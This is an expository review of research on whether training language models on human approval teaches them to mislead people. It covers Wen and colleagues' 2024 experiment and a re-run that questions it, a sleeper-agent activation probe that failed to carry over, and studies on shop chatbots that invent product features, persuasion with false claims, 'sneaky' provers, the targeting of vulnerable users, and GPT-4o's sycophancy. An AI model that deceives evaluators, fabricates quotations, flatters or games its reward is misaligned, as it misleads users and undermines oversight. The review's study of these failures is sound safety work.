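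The programming data suggest that evaluators did not try less hard when judging the trained model. They spent an average of 558 seconds on its programs and 540 on the starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. This small extra effort did not make up for the programs being harder to judge. For question answering, people used the full three minutes for both models, so the equal times are weaker evidence of equal effort.

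Evaluators approved more of the trained models' wrong answers with 100% confidence, but for wrong programs the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. The payment scheme supports this explanation, because many programmers did not claim full confidence despite a strong financial reason to do so.

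### Training on correctness instead

If flaws in the training reward caused the effect, a model trained on correctness itself should mislead people less. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding the model only for choosing the right answer or passing all of a problem's unit tests. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose in both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. The researchers take the gain in correctness as evidence that their training code worked, since faulty code might have failed to improve correctness under any reward.

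The two tasks differ in how well they isolate the cause. In programming, the original reward and the correctness reward both ran unit tests, differing only in which tests a program had to pass. After the model was trained on all the tests, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely. This is good evidence that an easy set of tests contributed to the original result.

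In question answering, the correctness reward did not depend on the model's argument, so it did not encourage persuasive arguments. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". The comparison therefore changed both the accuracy of the reward and whether it depended on the argument. A reward for correct answers with good arguments would have shown whether accuracy alone is enough to keep the false positive rate down. Approval can also understate progress, because evaluators gave little credit to a model that had become more accurate but explained its answers badly.

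### A detector that did not carry over

A detector that examines a model's internal activity might recognise misleading outputs that people cannot. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for sleeper agents. They used two short exchanges in which a model is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in one exchange from those in the other to get a direction. The detector scores an output by how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

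The detector separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network on the activations, and tried many settings and several layers of the model. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

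The researchers conclude that success at detecting intended sophistry is a poor guide to whether a method will detect the unintended kind. A sleeper agent writes flawed code when it encounters a trigger, and switching into that mode may leave a clear trace in its activations. A model that writes a plausible but wrong program may never represent the program as wrong, so there may be no such trace to find. The probe may have failed for that reason, or because the model represented the error in a form the probe missed. The test covered one family of methods, and the result is not evidence that the model knew its answers were false.

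### Limits that Wen and colleagues acknowledge

The experiment covers two kinds of task, reading long passages and solving algorithmic problems. Wen and colleagues expect similar results in open-ended question answering and everyday software engineering, because human judgements and the rewards based on them have weaknesses there too, but they did not test this. They also asked evaluators only to judge whether answers were right or wrong. Evaluators who had to mark each unsupported claim or explain each step of a program might have been harder to mislead.

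The researchers also did not vary the evaluators' ability or time limit. This matters most for question answering, where three minutes was enough to read only about a fifth of a typical passage. A reader could catch many of the published errors, including the invented quotations, by checking the passage. Evaluators given half an hour per question might have approved far fewer of them. Without such a group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of more persuasive arguments from the effect of evaluators reading so little of the passage.

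## The re-run that challenged the experiment, and the authors' reply

The evaluators in the 2024 experiment had time to read about a fifth of a typical passage. The reward models for question answering received none of it, and the language models in training received about a tenth. Chandna and colleagues found this in the published code, which they had planned to reuse for a study of AI feedback. They posted their findings on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025 and later presented them as a poster at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had accepted the original paper a year earlier.

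They think it is clear in theory that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They object that the 2024 experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary RLHF, which uses annotators' judgements, has this effect.

### Training without the story

In the question-answering task, the code gave the reward model the question, both options and the model's argument, but not the passage, which was usually a story. The researchers both trained and used the task-specific reward model without the passage. The general reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations, but it also scored arguments without the passage while the language model was being trained.

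Without the story, a reward model cannot check an answer. It can only score how closely an argument resembles the ones people approved, so a right answer scores higher than a wrong one only if its argument sounds better.

The language model had a similar problem. The code cut its input to 482 tokens, while the average passage has about 5,000. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but the researchers used less than an eighth of that limit. Chandna and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, came out a couple of months before the paper.

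To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o each full story, the shortened version, the question and the two options. GPT-4o first answered the question from the full story, and was correct 95% of the time on the training set and 92% on the validation set. It then judged whether the shortened story was enough to settle the answer unambiguously, and rated 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set insufficient.

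"Unambiguously" is a strict standard, since an excerpt can make one answer more likely without settling the question. But the models' accuracy also suggests that the excerpts gave them little useful information. The original starting model was right about 52% of the time, while guessing between two options would give 50%. A model that answered correctly whenever the excerpt was sufficient, and guessed otherwise, would score only about 57% on the validation set. The model therefore had little room to improve under any reward, so it is much less surprising that Wen and colleagues found correctness barely changed.

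### A model that always chose the same letter

Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code with the general reward and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that a trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

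A model that always answers B is right about half the time if the researchers have balanced the options, however convincing its arguments become. Chandna and colleagues think the model learned to guess and then invent quotations and facts to cover its lack of information, and that the reward model could not penalise this because it had no story to check them against.

They also write that the paper never mentions the missing information, which is slightly too strong. In an appendix table, Wen and colleagues list the inputs used at each stage of training, and the entry for the task-specific reward model includes the question, options, answer and argument, but no passage. A careful reader could have noticed this. However, the table also lists no passage for the language model, which did receive a shortened one, so the reader could equally have assumed the list was abbreviated. The table doesn't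 show that the code removed nine-tenths of a typical story.

### The corrected run

For the corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the reward model and the language model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B because the language model now had to accept longer inputs. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, where the original model had argued only after choosing. They rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the one in the earlier debate study that supplied the human judgements for the task-specific reward.

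| Run | Language model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, general reward | Llama 2, original prompts | Shortened for the language model, none for the reward model | About 52% → about 50% |
| Corrected run | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full for both | 49% → 72% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Shortened for the language model, none for the reward model | Stayed close to 50% |

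The figures of 49% and 72% come from a note that compares the corrected run with the original. In an appendix, Chandna and colleagues describe a rise from 36% to 70% over 30,000 training episodes, but they do not reconcile the two starting figures. With two options, 36% is well below chance, so some outputs probably contained no valid answer. If the model guessed at random whenever it answered, about 28% of its outputs would have been invalid. They report that the model sometimes ran out of space for reasoning before reaching an answer, especially during the first 75 of 536 training steps. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to finish in the required format. Both final figures are at least 20 points above chance, and the trained model no longer favoured one letter.

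The new prompts changed more than the order of reasoning. They instruct the reward model to judge whether the answer and the argument are correct, and to give its highest scores when both are. They also describe an automatic check that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and instruct the reward model not to trust quotations that fail it. This targets the invented quotations that had misled evaluators in 2024. The corrected run shows that training works well when the reward model has the full story and guidance on how to use it. It is less informative about rewards learned from hurried people, who may not check quotations.

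### What the ablation isolates

In an ablation, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but took the full story away again, leaving the reward model with no story and the language model with a shortened one. Accuracy then rose little above chance. Because the other changes stayed in place, the difference between 72% with the full story and roughly 50% without it is good evidence that access to the story mattered a great deal. The ablation does not show how much each model's loss of the story contributed, because the researchers changed both at once.

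The ablation is harder to compare with the original experiment. Both lacked the story, but accuracy fell slightly in the original and not in the ablation. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward while correctness falls, so by this definition it had already disappeared before they restored the story. The cause could be either the new language model or the new prompts, which they did not test separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it would depend on one particular model or on prompts that a small increase in realism would change.

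This finding conflicts with another of their claims, that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because in the ablation the information was missing and the reward hacking, as they define it, did not occur. The original result could still have depended on the story being missing, but showing this would require running the original model and prompts with full stories, most of which are too long for Llama 2.

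Their definition is also narrower than the claim they are testing. The claim is that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness, so correctness does not have to fall. In the ablation, the training reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect if the model was learning to sound more convincing. Only human evaluators could show whether its arguments would have convinced people.

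Chandna and colleagues used no human evaluators. They argue that a model generally has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so the absence of reward hacking makes an effect on people unlikely. This is a reasonable argument about approval rising without correctness, but it does not cover the evaluator false positive rate. In the earlier three-answer example, moderate training more than doubled that rate while correctness rose by about as much as in the corrected run. The corrected model still answered 28% of the questions incorrectly, and no one has measured how convincing those answers are.

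The corrected run also covers only one of the three original setups. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run the task-specific reward, though they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems, since its reward model was given no stories, even during fitting. Computing power was their main constraint. Each long run took about three days on eight A100 processors, and they could do only one at a time.

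### The programming task

Chandna and colleagues inspected the programming setup but did not repeat its training. The code limited both the problem description and the model's program to 384 tokens. They added a marker to the end of each description and checked whether truncation removed it. It did in roughly 30% of cases according to their detailed account, and about 35% according to their summary. Some of the reference solutions were also longer than 384 tokens, so the model could not have written them in full.

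They suggest two ways these limits could have made programs harder to read. Losing reward when a program runs out of space gives a model an incentive to write compactly. A model that is given only part of a problem may also add complicated code to cover the missing requirements. Either could help explain why the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more branching paths.

They are much less confident about the programming result than about question answering, and would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of it. About two-thirds of the descriptions fitted in full, and the released starting model solved 35% of the problems in their test, similar to the original figure. Another reason to doubt that the limits were the main cause is that the model Wen and colleagues trained to pass every test misled evaluators much less. Both runs probably used the same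 limits, and if they did, the choice of reward had an effect of its own.

Even if the truncation made no difference, the programming result would be weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the experiment used a two-test rule as its reward instead of a model fitted to human judgements.

### The authors' reply

The LessWrong post by Chandna and colleagues includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues, that the conference version omits. They write that they deliberately used flawed supervision to test whether a model trained under it would mislead people. Some of their reward models had artificial flaws, and others had flaws learned from real human preferences. They describe the work as a model organism, a system built with a known fault so that researchers can study it.

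They maintain that the deception itself was unintended. They did not prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if behaviour counted as "intended" whenever it came from a reward the model could exploit, the same would be true of behaviour that exploits ordinary preference models or automatic measures such as word overlap.

They also argue that the reward model's flaws were quite different from the evaluators'. The reward model was not given the story that the evaluators had in front of them. The model being trained therefore had to learn arguments that worked on people with more information than the reward model had, and its training provided no signal about how to do that.

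On realism, they reply that popular training software commonly truncates inputs. The largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others may not. They left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate people who have too little time to check a long source, and they cite earlier studies of debate in which the judge also could not read the whole passage. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere, but they still describe the result as unintended.

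The argument about evaluators is the strongest part of the reply. A reward model without access to the story gives higher scores to arguments that sound good in isolation, and these arguments also persuaded people who could have looked up the relevant passage. Chandna and colleagues' findings about the training code do not account for this. If anything, it is more striking that the arguments also worked on people, because they had more information than the reward model.

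The argument about realism is weaker. A hurried reader can still search for a name or a quotation, whereas the reward model had no text to search. Chandna and colleagues list the other help given to judges in the earlier debate study who could not read the story. Depending on the setting, they could hear an opposing argument or question the debaters, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. A reward model trained on their judgements without this help has to imitate decisions without the information behind them. The people in that study also had no time limit, so their judgements are a poor substitute for those of hurried readers.

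The reply also weakens the original paper's claim to novelty. Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with an earlier experiment whose rewards were "designed to be hacked", and said that their own result arose from "standard, innocuous practices". If they left out the story on purpose, their experiment is closer to the earlier one than they suggested. If they left it out by accident, the misleading behaviour was unintended, but the practice that produced it was not standard.

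### How the correctness-trained model fits in

As evidence that their training code worked, Wen and colleagues cited a model that became more accurate when it was rewarded only for right answers. This shows that the algorithm could raise a reward, but not that the model had enough information, because even small clues would have allowed some improvement. An excerpt was sometimes enough to determine the answer, and the wording of the options may also have favoured one over the other.

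This comparison does help to separate two problems that the ablation combined. A correctness reward relies on the answer key, so it does not need the story. If Wen and colleagues used the same shortened stories in this run, which seems likely since they describe no other change, the language model still lacked information but the reward did not. The experiments then fit into a grid:

| | Reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones | Reward cannot see the story |
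|---|---|---|
| **Language model sees the full story** | Corrected run: accuracy reaches about 70% | No experiment |
| **Language model sees a small part** | Correctness-trained model: correctness rises, and false positives increase much less | Original experiment and ablation: accuracy stays near 50% |

The bottom row suggests that a lack of information did not by itself make the language model misleading. The false positive rate rose sharply only when the reward also depended on how an argument sounded. But the correctness reward ignored arguments, which could account for part of the difference.

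Both sides can accept this result. Wen and colleagues see it as evidence that an imperfect reward teaches a model to mislead, and Chandna and colleagues identify the missing story as a major reason the reward was imperfect. The comparison cannot show whether a reward with only ordinary human flaws would also have taught the model to mislead.

The reply describes the situation in the empty cell, where a model knows the source well and its supervisor has not read it. This case is also the most relevant to future systems that know more than the people who judge them. Such a model might choose the truth because true answers are easier to defend, or it might learn that a well-chosen falsehood earns just as much reward. An experimenter could test this by repeating the corrected run with the story removed only from the reward model's input.

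### What the 2024 study still shows

The human measurements remain valid for the outputs that evaluators saw. People approved far more of the trained models' wrong outputs, and a fault in the training code does not change that.

The dispute is over what caused the change. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) usefully distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects that behaviour has, and why it happens. They generally ask for tests with people to support claims about effects on people, and for experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out alternatives to support claims about causes. Fluri, who worked on the re-run, also co-supervised this paper, which does not discuss the 2024 case.

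By this standard, the 2024 study has good evidence of an effect on people in its particular settings, and the re-run has none. The 2024 study's evidence that ordinary RLHF causes the effect is weak for question answering, because the study did not test a plausible alternative cause, the missing story. The re-run has better evidence about that cause, but it too changed several things at once.

Other researchers have often cited the 2024 result as evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which predates the re-run, presents it as a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF pipelines. After the re-run, the question-answering task no longer provides good support for that claim. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, still describes the result as models learning to mislead evaluators without being trained to. This description is easier to defend,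 since no one trained the models on deceptive examples, but it omits the conditions that made misleading arguments so rewarding.

Naboulsi's own experiments tested whether released models invent sources, which is a similar behaviour. They used 900 questions, including some for which no correct citation exists, and compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before that training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, partly because the trained models may be following the instruction to provide citations. Determining whether reward hacking is the cause would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do. The results therefore show that released models can invent evidence without the truncation found in the 2024 code, but not that human approval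 taught them to.

No one appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a corrected model, so the size of the effect in a sound RLHF pipeline is unknown. The original figures are probably too high for question answering, as Chandna and colleagues argue, because when the reward does not depend on whether an answer is right, persuasion is almost the only way to score well.

The coding problems make one part of the 2024 experiment a more useful example of evaluator error. The general-reward model had learned almost nothing about the stories, and if it behaved like the re-run models, it gave the same letter nearly every time. Evaluators judging its answers one by one still approved them 9.4 points more often than the starting model's. Its accuracy against the answer key did not improve, and counting the letters would have shown that something was wrong.

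## Other studies that compare approval with an independent measure of truth

The corrected re-run used no human evaluators, so it left open whether approval can rise without correctness when the training setup is sound. Other experiments address that question with tasks such as shopping advice, political argument and school mathematics. Most of them measure truth independently of the people giving approval. Most also simulate human approval at some stage, so the weight of each result depends on who supplied the reward and who judged the outputs.

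### An online shop with known products

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated online shop in which a chatbot advises customers. A customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer sees the prices at most, while the chatbot has a table of every product's features. Because the researchers generated the table, they know whether a purchase meets the requirement without asking anyone's opinion. They score each customer's decision as follows:

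- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product fails the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product meets the requirement

A customer who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $800 therefore gets a utility of 0.8.

No people took part in the training. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, played the customer, talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose the better service. In one version it chose straight after the conversations. In the other, which the researchers call partial hindsight, it first made a purchase and learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers then trained smaller models on about 10,000 of these comparisons, using either PPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. These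 are the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Customer satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell. The simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Because no decision scores below −1, at least 71% of them must have bought a product that failed their requirement.

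In one published conversation, a customer asks the chatbot trained on immediate feedback for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's table gives no resolution for the cheapest set, but the chatbot says the set has 8K, and the customer buys it.

A language model simulating a customer may approve more readily than a person would. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a simulated customer that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

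The researchers also tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
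|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by 0.05, and with about 100 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.14. An experimenter who used those ratings as gold labels would have judged the two chatbots equally good, although one of them left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among people who used that chatbot, the first rating did not correlate significantly with utility.

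This is good evidence that real people's approval can miss a large difference in correctness. It is weaker evidence about how training a chatbot affects the people who use it, because no group consulted an untrained chatbot, and the fall in utility during training appears only with simulated customers. The shop also gives customers no way to check a claim, whereas someone buying a real television could read the manufacturer's page. The customers' mistakes therefore come from incomplete information, as in the formal model of Lang and colleagues.

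Feedback given in hindsight can also miss errors. In another published conversation, a chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells a customer that a $950 dishwasher is the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model has them too. The customer buys the $950 model and would have no reason to complain on learning that it has adjustable racks. The utility score is 0.81, but a customer who learns only about the product they bought cannot detect the missing 0.19.

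### What the chatbot claimed and what its table contained

The same research group examined the chatbots' statements more closely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took the cheapest product in each scenario and made the feature the customer wanted present, absent or unspecified in the chatbot's table. A language model then classified what the chatbot had told the customer. The table gives the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that claimed the feature was present:

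| Feature in the chatbot's table | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged over the three equally sized conditions, the share of answers that matched the chatbot's table fell from about 71% to 44% during training, while the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The first row shows that a test containing only products with the feature would hide the problem, because the trained chatbot would appear more accurate than the untrained one.

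The researchers wanted to know whether training had confused the chatbot about the products or only changed what it said about them. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, or reliably contradict them as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that beliefs have little to do with claims. Training raised the index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it.

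That conclusion depends on multiple-choice answers being a fair measure of belief. If the conclusion is right, this case differs from the 2024 experiment, where the model may never have represented the errors in its wrong programs. Here the chatbot's instructions contained the correct information, and a direct question could often recover it.

Some of the misleading statements were *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered a customer's utility, holding the other kinds fixed. Paltering lowered it by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, while unverified claims lowered it by 0.58 before and 0.53 after. A fact-checker who marked each sentence separately would find nothing wrong with paltering, but the bad purchase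 that follows lowers the utility score.

These estimates are rougher than the figures on product features. A language model did the labelling, and when people labelled the same kinds of language, they barely agreed (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judging whether a true statement was meant to mislead is much harder than judging whether a chatbot claimed that a television has 8K resolution.

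There is limited evidence that the harm extended beyond the shop. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented content. Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate feedback lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on this test from 57% to 50% for question answering and from 58% to 51% for summaries. The test uses yes-or-no questions, so the model was not far above guessing before the training.

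### Selecting replies that change people's opinions

In the shop study, a language model stood in for the people whose approval served as the reward. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) took its reward from real people. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

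The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. In later conversations, they used best-of-N sampling: the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. They also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

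To measure accuracy, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, counting a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a subset, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
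| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, within chance | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting for persuasion therefore reduced accuracy by only about one claim in 45. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is much larger, but OpenAI does not publish how their training differed, so outsiders cannot tell whether human approval caused it. The reward model increased persuasion less with the most heavily trained commercial models, by 0.80 points in the third experiment and by no measurable amount in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

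The most persuasive replies contained the most factual claims. Of eight strategies the researchers gave the models, an instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. The share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, so people received more true claims but also many more false ones than before.

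Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have increased persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation is that participants responded to the amount of relevant-looking evidence and had little means of checking it during a nine-minute conversation. A reward based on their reactions would then favour making more claims, some of them false. This resembles the preference for long answers that Wu and Aji found in 2023.

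The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average. In those conditions the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across the experiments were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

Persuasiveness does not always cost accuracy. Among open models that had received identical fine-tuning, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

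This study differs from a test of ordinary RLHF because its models were instructed to persuade, so any sophistry was intended. It also measured changes in people's policy views rather than their approval of answers. Political opinions have no answer key, so the researchers could check only the supporting claims. The fact-checking model was related to several of the models it checked and may have shared some of their errors. Ratings from professional fact-checkers only partly address this concern.

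A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people. Greater persuasiveness makes opinion change a riskier signal to train on, although it is not evidence of lower accuracy.

### Advisers, debaters and hurried readers

Khan, Hughes and colleagues had already found, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), that selecting persuasive arguments can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on whether anyone argues back. They used questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used, and kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and found unambiguous. Judges saw the question and two possible answers but not the story.

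In a *consultancy*, one model that had read the story argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. In a *debate*, two models argued for opposite answers. Both formats had the same overall word limit. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

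An adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time still raised people's accuracy by 18 percentage points. People could question the adviser, and the quotations marked as checked gave them some reliable evidence. Evaluators in the 2024 RLHF experiment had no such check on quotations.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and having GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, pick the one most likely to convince a judge. With a single adviser, this helped arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, and judges became less accurate. An adviser that always convinced the judge would leave the judge with 50% accuracy, since it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In debates, the selection helped the side with the right answer more, and judges became more accurate.

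The same kind of selection for approval thus had opposite effects on accuracy. An opponent who has read the story can point out what an argument omits, which a judge without the story cannot do alone. However, most of the evidence on increasing persuasiveness comes from language-model judges. Khan and colleagues also only selected which arguments the judges saw and did not train a debater on human approval. A model under stronger optimisation might find arguments that neither the judge nor the opponent can answer.

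Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write convincing solutions to school mathematics problems for which the researchers already had the answers. A small language model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions. Training rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

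If v is the verifier's score and q is 1 when the solution fits the role and 0 when it does not, the prover's reward r(v, q) has to satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

In the helpful role, every correct solution therefore gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and convincingness matters only between equally correct solutions. A convincing wrong answer can no longer win as it did in the earlier three-answer example. The first condition requires a known answer to every training problem, and ordinary RLHF does not have these answers.

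People judged the solutions under time pressure, but their judgments did not affect the reward. As training progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The sneaky solutions also had subtler mistakes and more correct steps. A model can learn to fool hurried people by training against an automatic judge, which is the kind of transfer that Wen and colleagues claimed. However, the sneaky prover was rewarded for being wrong, so its success does not show that ordinary training would teach the same skill.

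Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone. It solved the most problems, but hurried readers found its solutions hard to evaluate, so human approval would have understated its progress. The same applies to the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness. The provers trained to be checkable wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

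### Learning from users

Companies can also train models on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied this with simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

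An average over all users can easily miss this. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The simulation shows that training can produce this behaviour, but whether real users would reward it as often depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

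The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

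Before the release, the company's automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

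The A/B tests and the new reward both included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The tests could therefore favour the same agreeable answers that training had encouraged, so a good result was weak evidence that the reward was sound. The expert testers disagreed with the users. They were also human, but they knew the company's written rules for how its models should behave and spent longer with the model.

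User feedback also helped expose the problem. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user reports, and concluded within two days that the model was not behaving as intended. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two can differ because users may like flattery at first but tire of it later.

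Neither account of the episode reports whether the update made more false statements, and much of the behaviour described, such as encouraging someone's anger, has no correct answer to check against. The episode shows that a company can release a model because users approved of it in tests, and later regret it, but not that those users accepted more false claims.

### When people's feedback improved truthfulness

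Training on human judgements has also made models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a benchmark of questions that can lead models to repeat common human misconceptions. These questions are a hard test for this kind of training, because evaluators who share a misconception might be expected to reward it.

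Some of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 may come from its training on answers written by contractors, which preceded RLHF. GPT-3 also had plenty of room to improve, and as in the earlier worked example, approval is most useful when evaluators readily notice many of a model's errors.

The benchmark's own paper, *TruthfulQA* (2021), later added results for InstructGPT and other new models. These models improved significantly on GPT-3, but the best of them was still far below the human score of 95%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT could still make up facts and fail to notice false premises in a question.

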